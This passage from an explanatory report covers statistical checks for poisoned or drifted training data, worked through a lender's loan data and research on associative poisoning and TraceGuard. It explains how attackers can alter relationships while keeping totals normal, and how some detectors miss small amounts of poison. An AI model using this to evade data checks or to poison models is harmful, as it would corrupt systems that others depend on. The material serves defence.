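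The test requires a lot of computation. A batch of 10,000 loans and an equal sample from the reference form nearly 200 million pairs, and doubling both samples quadruples that number. Gretton and colleagues also propose a version whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of records, but it needs more data to reach the same accuracy. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) sets the alarm level without permutations, which is hundreds of times faster but loses about a factor of √2 in power. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) keeps the permutations and approximates the kernel calculation instead.

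Speed matters less to the lender, which checks one batch a month, than to a company that checks data every minute. A bigger concern is that a permutation test assumes clean months differ only through random sampling. If applicants in December always differ from those in June, a clean December batch can get a very small p-value.

### Energy distance and neighbours

*Energy distance* uses the distances between records directly:

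energy distance = 2 × average distance between the two sets − average distance within the batch − average distance within the reference

The energy distance measures how much further apart records from different sets are, on average, than records from the same set. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) notes that it is zero only when the distributions are equal, and that it is a special case of MMD with a kernel built from distances. The lender doesn't have to choose a kernel width, but it still has to scale its columns, and it can't tune the measure to detect small clusters.

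Other tests use only which records are close together. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) groups them with energy distance and MMD because all start from the distances between pairs of records. A *nearest-neighbour test* links each record to the ones most like it and counts how often the neighbours come from the same dataset. The *Friedman–Rafsky test* joins all the records into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links between the batch and the reference. If poisoned loans form a tight group, their neighbours will mostly be other poisoned loans, and fewer links will connect the batch to the reference than expected by chance.

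### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

A *classifier two-sample test* checks whether a classifier can tell the new batch from the reference data. The owner labels every record "batch" or "reference", trains a classifier on half of them, and uses it to predict the labels of the other half. If both datasets come from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) uses a binomial test to check whether the classifier's accuracy is significantly different from 50%.

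The method needs no kernel, and a flexible classifier can find an unusual combination of columns that nobody specified. But accuracy barely rises when only a few records have changed. Suppose the lender takes 10,000 loans from each dataset and holds back half of each for testing. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, so the lender would need about 51.2% for a p-value below 0.01. The income swaps alter only 2% of the batch, so even the best possible classifier would be right about 51% of the time, and the batch would usually pass.

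The classifier's most confident predictions are more useful here. In the held-back data, about 52 of the low earners with large loans would come from the batch and only two or three from the reference. A good classifier would rank these loans among the most likely to belong to the batch, and the lender's auditors could start with them. Rabanser and colleagues use such rankings to show what has changed. MMD can produce a similar ranking if the owner scores each record by its average similarity to the batch minus its average similarity to the reference.

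### Embeddings for text and images

Text and images have no columns like income or loan amount. Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to judge similarity, because shifting a picture slightly changes many pixels but not the content. Owners therefore usually pass each item through a trained network that turns it into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. A good embedding gives similar numbers to items with similar content. The owner uses the same network to calculate embeddings for the batch and the reference, then applies MMD or another test to them. The query detector that Liu, Guo and Dong tested with contaminated references works this way.

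The result depends on the network as well as the data. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that two-sample tests can give different results for different representations of the same samples. A backdoor trigger such as a small mark in the corner of a picture may hardly change the embeddings if the network was trained to recognise objects and responds only weakly to the mark. The owner should avoid using a network trained on the candidate batch, since any poison in the batch could influence how the network represents the data.

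Reducing the data further makes the test simpler but discards more information. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses both more and less reduced data to monitor classifiers that screen for unsafe content. One detector applies KS to the classifier's scores, a single number per item. Another applies MMD to the embeddings, so it can respond to changes that don't affect the distribution of scores.

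The lender could likewise run its existing model on every loan and compare the predicted default risks. Each prediction depends on all the inputs, so the income swaps would move about 100 loans to the high-risk end and another 100 to the low-risk end. KS would probably not flag this, since the gap at either end is only about one percentage point, with a p-value of about 0.27. A chi-squared test with a separate band for the riskiest loans would flag it, because the lender expects so few loans in that band. Like any check on the inputs alone, a check on predicted risk would still miss outcomes that an insider has falsified.

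### How the tests perform

*Failing Loudly* was an early attempt to compare such tests on the high-dimensional data that modern models use. Rabanser and colleagues altered test images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They added noise, rotated and shifted images, removed examples of one class, or made *adversarial examples*, images with small changes designed to make a classifier err. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images it applied to. They tried to detect the change at a threshold of 0.05, using samples of 10 to 10,000 images and five random splits of the data.

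They ran the tests on raw pixels and on several compressed versions of the images. For KS, they tested each number in the representation separately and lowered the significance threshold to account for the number of tests. The table shows how often some combinations of test and representation detected a change, averaged over all the alterations.

| Test | Representation | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
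|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each number | Pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS on each number | Class probabilities from a trained classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD | Pixels | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| MMD | Output of an untrained compression network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier test | Old or new image | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, but their result doesn't show that the lender can rely on separate tests of its columns. A class probability depends on the whole image, so testing it can reveal a change in how the pixels combine. A test of the lender's income column alone would miss a change that affects only how income and loan amount combine.

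Results for individual alterations also differed widely from the averages. The best KS method detected weak noise in only 10% of trials with 10,000 images. When the sample contained only zeros, and some or all of them were also rotated, shifted and zoomed, it detected the change every time with 20 images. Detection also depended on the share of images altered. With 1,000 images, the same method detected a change in 84% of trials when all of them were altered, but in 54% when a tenth were. The paper suggests that looking for individual outliers might work better when only a tenth of the images are altered, and poison often makes up much less of a batch than that.

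The tests also flagged the original, unaltered MNIST data. The training and test images were supposed to be a random split, but the sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, yet the difference did not appear to harm the classifier. An admission check can likewise produce a very low p-value for a harmless difference in how two groups of records were collected.

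Rabanser and colleagues state that they do not offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks. Every compression maps some different images to the same representation, which an attacker could exploit. The adversarial examples in the experiment don't test this, because they were designed to fool an image classifier, not the detector.

More recent comparisons have not produced a single best test. *Beyond χ²* (2026) compares five tests on simulated data modelled on observations of the cosmic microwave background. It adds six kinds of contamination at increasing strength, with samples of 100, and repeats each setting 500 times. Two versions of MMD that combine several kernels performed much like PQMass, which counts how many points fall into different regions of the data. Energy distance was less sensitive to random calibration errors. In several scenarios, contamination had to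 be stronger for the classifier test to detect it, which fits the test's poor results on small samples in *Failing Loudly*.

*Beyond χ²* also checks the tests' false alarm rates. In 1,000 experiments with uncontaminated data and a 5% threshold, the rates ranged from 4.6% to 6.1%. Random variation could explain differences of that size, so none of the tests gained its sensitivity by flagging clean data much more often.

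*High-dimensional two-sample testing* (2026) found that how the tests rank depends on the data. MMD and energy distance had relatively high power on the Ionosphere dataset, a standard set of radar measurements. On another dataset, a nearest-neighbour test did best, and MMD and energy distance fell somewhat behind at larger sample sizes.

The lender can't tell from these results which test to use for loans. It could find out by taking past months that it believes are clean, swapping some incomes or changing some outcomes, and measuring how often each test flags the altered months and the untouched ones. Such a trial covers only the attacks the lender thinks of, but it uses the lender's own data and batch size.

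### Data validation in production pipelines

Many companies already compare new data with old data automatically, mostly to catch mistakes. Breck and colleagues (2019), among others, pointed out that errors in input data can damage a model's performance, and *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) starts from that point. These errors typically come from software bugs and changes in what a field means. If a broker's new software sends monthly incomes instead of annual ones, the recorded incomes fall to a twelfth of their usual size, and almost any comparison will reveal the error.

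Some systems check data against rules that people write. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, by Schelter, Lange and colleagues, describes one from Amazon in which users state what their data should look like, much as programmers write tests for code. The lender might require that every loan has a broker and that no income is negative. Such rules are easy to understand, but they cover only the errors that someone anticipated.

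In *Towards Unsupervised Data Quality Validation on Dynamic Data*, Redyuk, Markl and Schelter (2020) argue that knowledge of the data is often incomplete and that data change over time. They therefore propose a method that needs neither handwritten rules nor labelled examples of errors. *Automating Data Quality Validation for Dynamic Data Ingestion* (Redyuk, Kaoudi and colleagues, 2021) has the same aim for data that arrive continually.

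An automatic system can instead calculate summary figures for each batch, such as averages and the share of missing values, and compare them with those of earlier batches. Shankar and colleagues found that existing methods of this type raised too many false alarms. In a case study at a large technology company, their method improved *precision*, the share of alarms that point to real errors, by a factor of 2.1 on average. Precision also matters for an admission check, because staff who have investigated many harmless batches may stop looking closely.

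Figures for a whole batch can hide a problem in a small part of it. In 2024, Bylois tested checks on parts of a batch, using two datasets and seven kinds of artificial error, and reported significant improvements over whole-batch figures. The same approach could help against poisoning. Suppose a broker brings in 100 of the month's 10,000 loans and reports incomes under $30,000 for 50 of them instead of the usual 20. The month's total of such loans rises from 2,000 to 2,030, an increase of less than one standard deviation. Among that broker's own loans, the increase is 7.5 standard deviations. Testing every broker separately would produce more false alarms unless the lender adjusted its thresholds.

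A validation system's good record against software errors is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker. A bug usually affects many records in the same way, while an attacker can choose changes that keep the totals normal. Income swaps, for example, would pass every check for missing or impossible values. The lender should still run these basic checks before the statistical tests, because an unnoticed change from annual to monthly incomes would hide any sign of poison in the same batch.

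## Comparing the strength of relationships

A test on whole records can flag the broker's income swaps, but a measure such as MMD returns a single distance and doesn't identify the columns involved. To find them, the lender can calculate *relationship strength*, a number for how closely two variables vary together, for each pair of columns in the batch and the reference. The swaps weaken the link between income and loan amount, so the number for that pair would be lower in the batch.

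### Measures of association

*Pearson correlation* suits two numerical columns, such as income x and loan amount y:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. The correlation is 1 if all the records lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no straight-line trend. It can be 0 even when the columns are closely related, for example if mid-career clients borrow much more than beginners and people near retirement. It is also sensitive to extreme values. A single income mistyped as $85 million can reduce a correlation of 0.5 across 10,000 records to nearly zero.

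For two yes-or-no columns, the lender can write 1 for yes and 0 for no and use the same formula. It then simplifies to the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC:

MCC = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √( n₁ × n₀ × m₁ × m₀ )

The values n₁₁, n₁₀, n₀₁ and n₀₀ are the numbers of records with each pair of answers. The first column has n₁ yes answers and n₀ no answers, and the second has m₁ yes answers and m₀ no answers.

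Suppose the lender also records whether a client applied online. Half of the clients did, half of the loans are above the median of the reference, and whether a client applied online is independent of whether the loan is above that median. An attacker wants the model to associate online applications with large loans. He changes "no" to "yes" in 500 records of large loans, and "yes" to "no" in 500 records of smaller ones. The table compares this attack with one a tenth the size.

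| Records in the batch | Clean | 1,000 altered | 100 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, loan above median | 2,500 | 3,000 | 2,550 |
| Online, smaller loan | 2,500 | 2,000 | 2,450 |
| Not online, loan above median | 2,500 | 2,000 | 2,450 |
| Not online, smaller loan | 2,500 | 3,000 | 2,550 |
| All online applications | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All loans above median | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| MCC | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
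| χ² | 0 | 400 | 4 |

The marginal distributions do not change. With two yes-or-no columns, the χ² for independence equals the number of records times MCC², so the test easily detects the larger attack. The smaller attack gives a p-value of about 0.046 and would go undetected at the lender's threshold of 0.01. Altering a tenth as many records reduces χ² to a hundredth.

*Cramér's V* extends this to columns with more than two categories:

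V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of records and k is the number of categories in whichever column has fewer. V runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for the strongest possible relationship, and for two yes-or-no columns it equals the absolute value of the MCC. It tends to be too high when there are many categories. With 100 equally busy brokers and three income bands, a batch of 10,000 loans gives a V of about 0.1 even if brokers and incomes are unrelated, because random variation alone produces a χ² of about 198. In the far larger reference, V would be close to 0. The lender should therefore compare the batch with random samples of 10,000 loans from the reference rather than with the whole reference.

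*Mutual information*, or MI, measures how far the joint distribution is from what independence would produce:

MI = Σ P(x, y) × ln( P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) )

The sum covers every combination of values. MI is 0 only if the columns are independent, so unlike correlation it can also detect curved relationships. For the 1,000 altered records it is about 0.020. Multiplying MI by twice the number of records gives a value close to χ², in this case 403, so for columns of categories the two measures provide almost the same evidence. For numerical columns, the lender has to sort the values into bands or estimate MI from the distances between neighbouring records. MI has no sign, so if an attacker reversed a relationship without changing its strength, MI could stay the same while the correlation went from 0.3 to −0.3.

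### Testing whether a relationship has changed

A correlation calculated from 10,000 records varies by chance, and the amount depends on the correlation itself. For bell-shaped data its standard deviation is about 0.01 when the true correlation is 0 but only about 0.002 when it is 0.9. The statistician Ronald Fisher found a transformation that makes the variation nearly constant:

z = ½ × ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

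The standard deviation of z is about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the correlation. To compare a batch of n records with a reference of m, the lender divides the difference between the two z values by

√( 1/(n − 3) + 1/(m − 3) )

Suppose income and loan amount have a correlation of 0.50 in the reference and 0.48 in the batch, which gives z values of 0.549 and 0.523. With the lender's very large reference, the difference is about 2.6 standard deviations and the p-value is about 0.008.

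Fisher's formula can be very inaccurate for yes-or-no columns. In the income example, the MCC between having an income under $30,000 and having a loan above $40,000 is −0.163 in a clean batch. After 20 swaps it is −0.146, a change of 1.7 standard deviations by Fisher's formula, so the batch would pass. But low earners with large loans are so rare that this MCC varies much less than the formula assumes. Its true standard deviation is about 0.0036, so the change is more than four standard deviations. Instead of using the formula, the lender can draw many random samples of 10,000 loans from the reference and measure how much the MCC varies among them.

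Even then, a coefficient summarizes the whole table in one number, so a change in a rare combination may have little effect on it. After those 20 swaps, the batch has 25 low earners with large loans, about nine standard deviations above the 5 the lender expects. If the lender knows which combination matters, it should count that combination directly.

Usually it doesn't know, and compares all the pairs together. A *correlation matrix* lists the correlation of every column with every other. Suppose the lender had 50 numerical columns, most of them unrelated. There would be 1,225 pairs, and testing each at a threshold of 0.01 would flag about 12 of them in a clean month. The lender could instead reduce the difference between the two matrices to a single figure. Which figure works better depends on the attack:

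| Change in the batch | Largest difference in any pair | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.035 | About 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.005 |
| One correlation shifts by 0.05 | About 0.05 | Rises by about half a standard deviation |
| All 1,225 shift by 0.005 | Hardly changes | Rises by about six standard deviations |

The largest difference in correlation is better for detecting an attacker who targets one relationship, while the sum of the differences is better for detecting one who slightly disturbs many. If the columns are related, chance shifts several correlations at once, so the lender again needs samples from the reference data to learn how much variation is normal.

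### Associative poisoning

Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, studied an attack that changes only relationships. They wanted to control which features appear together in the images that a model generates, without access to its training process. Their attack shifts records between the four combinations of two yes-or-no features, F₁ and F₂. Let a, b, c and d be the original shares of the four combinations and δ the size of the shift:

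| | F₂ = no | F₂ = yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ = no | a + δ | b − δ | a + b |
| F₁ = yes | c − δ | d + δ | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | 1 |

Each row and each column contains one +δ and one −δ, which cancel, so both marginal distributions stay fixed. A positive δ makes the features occur together more often, and a negative δ less often. If the features were independent before the change, the MCC afterward is δ divided by a constant that depends only on the marginals. In the example of online applications, δ is 0.05, the constant is 0.25, and the MCC is 0.2.

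An attacker can also erase a real relationship by choosing δ = bc − ad, which makes the features independent. The broker's income swaps move the batch toward independence. After 195 swaps, the batch would contain 200 low earners with large loans, the number expected if income and loan size were independent.

For numerical columns, Mohus and colleagues exchange values between records, as the broker does. Exchanging the y values of records i and j changes the covariance, the numerator of the correlation divided by n, by

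(xᵢ − xⱼ)(yⱼ − yᵢ) / n

An exchange doesn't change the averages or variances, so the attacker can tell from the two records alone whether it will raise or lower the correlation. The paper proves that this is impossible for mutual information, because the effect also depends on how all the other records are distributed.

Mohus and colleagues describe how hard an attack is to notice by defining three levels of detector for data with N records and M features. Each detector checks whether some known property of the clean data still holds.

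| Level | What the detector knows | Computation grows with | Memory grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number of records | N | Constant |
| 1 | The marginal distribution of each feature | N × M | M |
| 2 | The joint distribution of each pair of features | N × M² | M² |

Only the level-2 detector can notice associative poisoning. The paper calls such a detector infeasible in practice and says the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of features, but the paper's own formulas give quadratic growth. For 50 columns and 10,000 loans, the lender has to update about 12 million counts, which a computer can do in moments. The claim of infeasibility is stronger for images, where an attacker can choose a feature that nobody has labelled, such as the background colour. The paper also considers it unrealistic to have a dataset that is guaranteed to be clean, and without one there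 are no trustworthy joint distributions to compare new data with.

Mohus and colleagues tested the attack on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and Recipe1M, a collection of recipes with photographs. They replaced training images to shift the balance between two features and trained two kinds of image generator, Diffusion-GAN and DDPM-IP. For each combination they trained ten clean and ten poisoned models. Other models then labelled the features in the generated images.

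| Features | Generator | MCC, clean models | MCC, poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open, wearing lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.131 | 0.483 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.135 | 0.440 |
| Mouth slightly open, wearing lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 | 0.201 |
| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 | 0.161 |
| Olive oil, eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.143 | −0.117 |
| Vanilla extract, baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.000 | 0.275 |

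All six changes in the MCC were statistically significant. For olive oil and eggs, MI fell from 0.010 to 0.007 because the attack weakened an existing negative relationship. A defender who looked only for unusually high MI would have missed this attack. Attacks on numerical features (the average amounts of red, green and blue in an image) were less reliable. With DDPM-IP, an attempt to strengthen the correlation between green and blue slightly weakened it.

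The generated images are less convincing evidence of stealth than the proof about the training data. No feature became significantly more or less common, but the models varied so much that only a large change could have been significant. In one comparison of 20 models, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%. The paper also describes image quality as nearly identical, although its tests found a significant difference in three of the six cases. It argues that a victim would have no clean models to compare with.

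These attacks also used a lot of poisoned data. The one on cheekbones and sex replaced 70,170 of 121,599 training images, or 58%. Based on the shares the paper gives, this raised the MCC between the two features in the training data from about −0.25 to more than 0.9, which would be obvious to anyone with a clean reference for them. In another experiment, on the mouth and lipstick features, the effect on the generated images was significant when the attacker controlled 10% of the data but not at 5%. The experiment used ten models for each percentage, so it could easily have missed a weaker effect at 5%.

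For comparison, if an attacker controls 10% of a batch the same size as the lender's and alters only half of those records, the MCC between online applications and large loans rises to 0.1 and χ² rises to 100. The lender can easily detect an attack of that size if it has labelled columns and a trusted reference.

The paper proposes a two-stage defence but does not test it. The defender calculates MI or a similar measure for every pair of labelled features and treats the most extreme pairs as suspicious. The defender then makes the features in each suspicious pair independent of each other by resampling the data, correcting labels or applying the attack in reverse. A small trusted dataset or expert review could help choose the pairs. Mohus and colleagues acknowledge that labels are often unavailable, that the second stage may discard a lot of data, and that harmless relationships can be stronger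 than malicious ones.

That last problem would be serious for the lender. Income and loan amount are closely related for good reasons, so this defence might select them and destroy information the model needs. It might also overlook a pair whose relationship an attacker had erased, because an MCC of 0 isn't extreme. Comparing each relationship with its strength in the reference avoids both mistakes, provided the reference is clean.

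### Three-way relationships and changes in the mix of customers

Three variables can be dependent even though every pair of them is independent. Suppose the lender adds a third yes-or-no column for whether the client has been in the current job for more than two years. In clean data, each of the eight combinations of answers has 1,250 records. An attacker takes 1,000 records with an odd number of yes answers, 250 from each odd combination, and reverses the answer about the job. The four combinations with an even number of yes answers now have 1,500 records each, and the other four have 1,000 each.

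Any two answers still appear together in one even and one odd combination, so each pair of answers still has 1,000 + 1,500 = 2,500 records. The MCC and mutual information of every pair remain 0. But a chi-squared test on all eight combinations gives a statistic of 400, the same as for the earlier attack that altered 1,000 records.

A model that adds up the separate effects of its inputs cannot learn such a pattern, but decision trees and neural networks can. The lender could test every combination of three columns, but 50 columns have 19,600 of them. MMD with a Gaussian kernel can in principle detect three-way changes without testing each combination separately, though a small change may be hard to detect among so many columns.

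Comparing relationships can also raise a false alarm when the mix of customers changes. Suppose the lender's usual clients apply online half the time and take a loan above the median half the time, independently. Students and pensioners have so far been a negligible share of its business. In both groups, too, applying online and taking a large loan are independent. This month each group makes up 10% of the batch:

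| Group | Share of batch | Apply online | Loan above median | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual clients | 80% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Students | 10% | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Pensioners | 10% | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Whole batch | 100% | 50% | 50% | 21.8% |

If the two facts were independent in the whole batch, 25% of records would have both. The MCC is (0.218 − 0.25)/0.25, or about −0.13, and χ² is about 164. Each group behaves as it did before, and neither column's marginal distribution has changed, so in these two columns the batch looks just like one with associative poisoning.

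Calculating the MCC within each group removes the false alarm, because the MCC is 0 in all three groups. This requires the lender to know which groups matter and to record them correctly. It also makes the check less sensitive, because with only 1,000 students, the standard deviation of their MCC is about 0.03 instead of 0.01. If the groups come from what brokers report, a dishonest broker can also put a client in whichever group makes a false record look normal.

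### Rules learned from trusted data

*Conformance Constraint Discovery* (Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020) turns relationships between columns into rules that apply to each record, whereas correlations describe a batch as a whole. A *conformance constraint* sets limits on a weighted sum of numerical columns that hardly varies in the reference data.

Suppose the lender stores the amount paid out to the client, the fee, and the total debt on the first day. Each varies widely, but total − payout − fee is always zero apart from rounding. If someone changes only one of the three figures, the record breaks this rule, even if each figure is ordinary by itself.

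Fariha and colleagues find such combinations with a version of principal component analysis, which splits the variation in a dataset into uncorrelated combinations of its columns. Analysts generally keep the combinations that vary most and discard the rest. This method relies most on those that vary least, because they make the strictest rules. For each combination, the limits are

average ± 4 × standard deviation

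If the values follow a bell curve, about 99.99% of reference records fall within them. A record outside the limits gets a violation score of

1 − exp( −distance beyond the limit / standard deviation )

The score approaches 1 as the record moves further from the limit. The method then averages the scores for all the rules, giving more weight to combinations with less variation.

Their main experiment used flight records. For daytime flights, the arrival time minus the departure time is close to the duration, so subtracting the duration as well gives about 0. An overnight flight breaks this rule because its arrival time is earlier in the day than its departure time. A flight that leaves at 22:30, takes 458 minutes and lands at 06:10 gives −1,438 minutes. Fariha and colleagues used daytime flights both to learn the rules and to train a linear model to predict delays. On other daytime flights,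 the average violation was 0.02% and the model's average error was about 19. On overnight flights, the figures were 27.68% and about 81. The method did not use the delays, so it could work for the lender before any loan had been repaid or defaulted.

The method can also divide the data by the values of a column with at most 50 categories and learn separate limits for each category. In an experiment with sensor data, 15 people each began with one activity, such as sitting or walking, and then switched activities one person at a time. The amount of violation rose as more people switched. A comparison method that learned one set of rules for everyone missed the change because the group as a whole was still doing much the same activities.

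Poisoned records in the reference data loosen the rules by increasing the standard deviation. Suppose some of the lender's reference records break the payout rule, all by the same amount. Once they make up about 6% of the reference data, the limits are wide enough to include them, so a new record with the same fault passes.

Fariha and colleagues tested their rules on natural drift and on predicting model errors, not on poisoning. The basic method finds only linear relationships, and it is of little use if no combination of columns is nearly constant. It also cannot detect associative poisoning that changes how often common combinations of values occur. An online application for a large loan is normal, so a rule that checks individual records cannot detect that a batch contains 3,000 of them instead of 2,500. A related tool, *CoCo* (2021), shows users how far a new dataset violates the rules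 and suggests corrections to individual records. In an admission check, applying such corrections automatically could repair a carelessly falsified record and remove the evidence of tampering.

### Agreement between images and text

For images with captions, a defender can check whether records with similar images also have similar text. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao et al., 2026) uses this idea to remove poisoned examples from training data. *TraceGuard* argues that a few poisoned examples can change a model only if they all push it in the same direction, and that this consistency leaves patterns in the data. For example, if an attacker attaches one phrase to many different pictures, those records will have similar text but dissimilar images.

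TraceGuard uses publicly available networks to turn images and text into embeddings, then calculates six features for each example. The first is how similar the example's text is to the text of its nearest neighbours by image, and the second is how similar its image is to the images of its nearest neighbours by text. The next two measure how much the image neighbours and text neighbours disagree. The last two are how common a phrase is in the dataset and whether deleting it would make the text fit the image's neighbours better.

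Different attacks stand out on different features, so TraceGuard combines the features into five rankings and counts how many rankings place each example in the top 10%. It looks for a cutoff that separates examples with high counts from the rest, then refines the selection using phrases that the suspicious examples share.

TraceGuard compares examples with others in the same dataset, so it doesn't need a trusted reference, although the dataset's owner must still trust the public networks that produce the embeddings. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones. The next best filter, VDC, removed 46.9% of poisoned examples and 23.0% of clean ones. These are shares of individual examples, so they can't be compared directly with an admission check's detection and false alarm rates, which count whole batches.

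Removing most of the poisoned examples did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a separate trial, removing only the examples that TraceGuard had correctly identified left the attack's success rate at 79%, while removing all the poisoned examples reduced it to less than 2%.

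Li and colleagues also varied the amount of poison in an attack called BadCLIP++. TraceGuard worked well when 20% of the data was poisoned but missed the poison at all four rates they tried between 0 and 5%. On clean datasets, it removed 5–10% of the examples when the data came from one source and 20% when the data came from several. An owner therefore cannot conclude that a batch is poisoned just because TraceGuard removed part of it, particularly if the batch mixes data from different sources.

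## How well the new data fit a vetted model

The lender can also use a model to compare the batch with the reference, because a trained model combines all the columns it uses into a single prediction. The lender can test how well a model trained on the reference predicts the outcomes in the batch. Or it can train one model with the batch and one without, and see which predicts outcomes in the reference better.

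### Residuals and R²

Suppose the lender also has a model that predicts the interest it earns on each loan. Let x be the size of the loan in tens of thousands of dollars and y the interest in thousands of dollars, both measured from their usual averages. In the reference,

y = 2x + noise

where the noise follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each extra $10,000 lent brings in $2,000 more interest, give or take about $1,000. A record's *residual* is its actual outcome minus the predicted one, and *R²* compares the residuals with the overall variation in outcomes:

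R² = 1 − Σ(residual²) / Σ(y − ȳ)²

R² is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the model does only as well as predicting the batch's average every time. It is negative if the model does worse.

If loan size, x, has a variance of 4, the outcomes have a variance of 2² × 4 + 1 = 17. Noise accounts for 1 of the 17, so R² is 16/17, or 0.94. If the lender stops making its smallest and largest loans, and the variance of x falls to 0.25, the outcomes have a variance of 2, half of it noise, and R² falls to 0.50. This is covariate drift, and the model is as accurate as before, with a typical error of $1,000. R² falls because loan size varies less and so accounts for a smaller share of the variance in outcomes.

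Suppose instead loan sizes stay the same, but an insider picks 1% of the loans, regardless of size, and raises the recorded interest on each by 5, or $5,000. The average squared residual rises to 1 + 0.01 × 25 = 1.25, and the variance of the outcomes rises to about 17.25, so R² is still 0.93.

| Batch of 10,000 | R² | Average residual | Average squared residual | Residuals above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
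| Clean | 0.94 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Clean, loan sizes vary less | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1% of outcomes raised by 5 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 1.25 | About 84 |

A minimum R² of 0.80 would flag the harmless batch and admit the poisoned one. The insider could falsify more than 11% of the outcomes in this way before R² fell below 0.80.

Limits like this are in use. IBM's *Configuring quality evaluations*, last updated in June 2025, describes model-monitoring software with a default lower limit of 80% for R², which users can change. The page lists the same lower limit for log-loss and the false positive rate, although lower values of both are better, so 80% looks like a generic starting value. In July 2026, IBM's *Evaluation metrics* still listed R² but gave no limit, while *Accuracy evaluation metric* still gave the 80% default for accuracy. The R² default may therefore still apply, but the last clear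 confirmation is from 2025.

According to an older IBM page, *R-squared in Watson OpenScale quality metrics*, a falling R² means that new data are becoming significantly different from the training data. That is true of the batch with less varied loans, but the lower R² doesn't tell the lender whether the relationship between x and y has changed. R² can also be low when new data vary more. *R2 for regression models*, from the documentation of the engineering library GEMSEO, gives an example in which a fitted cubic curve has an R² below 0.5 on test points, and attributes this partly to the test inputs covering a wider range than the training inputs.

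A stricter limit on R² would catch the insider. In clean batches of 10,000 with the usual loan sizes, R² varies by only about 0.001, so a drop from 0.941 to 0.928 stands out. But a fall in the variance of x from 4 to 3.2 would cause the same drop without any poison. If the variance rose to 5 in the month of the attack, R² would stay at 0.94 and hide the poison.

The residuals are more informative. The average residual of a clean batch has a standard deviation of 0.01, so an average of 0.05 is five standard deviations too high. The average squared residual is about 18 standard deviations too high. Counting large residuals also identifies most of the falsified records, which an auditor can examine. None of these figures changes when loan sizes become less varied.

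In *R²*, an article on machine learning in the earth sciences, Martin recommends using other measures alongside R², particularly the average absolute error, because outliers can affect R² disproportionately. In the lender's example, the average absolute error is 0.80 for both clean batches and 0.84 for the poisoned one, a difference of about seven standard deviations. Martin also warns that R² does not measure the slope. If the lender fitted a new line to the batch and found a slope of 3 with a noise variance of 2.25, R² would be 0.94, as in the reference.

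### The Chow test

The *Chow test*, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, checks whether two datasets need different regression coefficients. For the lender's line, the coefficients are the slope and the intercept, the predicted y when x is 0. The lender fits one line to the batch and reference together, then a separate line to each. Separate lines always fit at least as well, so the question is whether they fit better than chance would explain:

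F = ( (S_all − S_batch − S_ref) / k ) / ( (S_batch + S_ref) / (n + m − 2k) )

Each S is the sum of squared residuals for one of the three fits, k is the number of coefficients, and n and m are the numbers of records in the batch and the reference. If the coefficients are the same, F is usually close to 1. With two coefficients and this much data, it exceeds 4.6 only 1% of the time.

The batch with less varied loans would normally pass, because its line is the same. In the batch with the raised outcomes, the intercept is 0.05 too high, and F is typically about 13 or 14. But an insider who raised half of the chosen outcomes by 5 and lowered the other half by 5 would leave the slope and intercept unchanged. That batch would usually pass the Chow test, although its average squared residual would still be 1.25.

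The test can also raise a false alarm when the true relationship is curved. If y = x², the best straight line has a slope of 1 for values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a slope of 3 for values spread evenly between 1 and 2. A change in loan sizes would then produce different coefficients even though the relationship had not changed. The lender should first check that its model fits the reference well across the whole range of x. The Chow test also assumes that the noise is equally large in both datasets.

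### Log-loss for yes-or-no outcomes and text

The lender's main model predicts a probability of default, so *log-loss* suits it better than R². With y = 1 for a default and y = 0 for a repaid loan, and p the predicted probability of default,

log-loss = −(1/n) × Σ ( y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) )

A default costs 3.0 if the model gave it a probability of 5%, but only 0.7 if the model gave it 50%.

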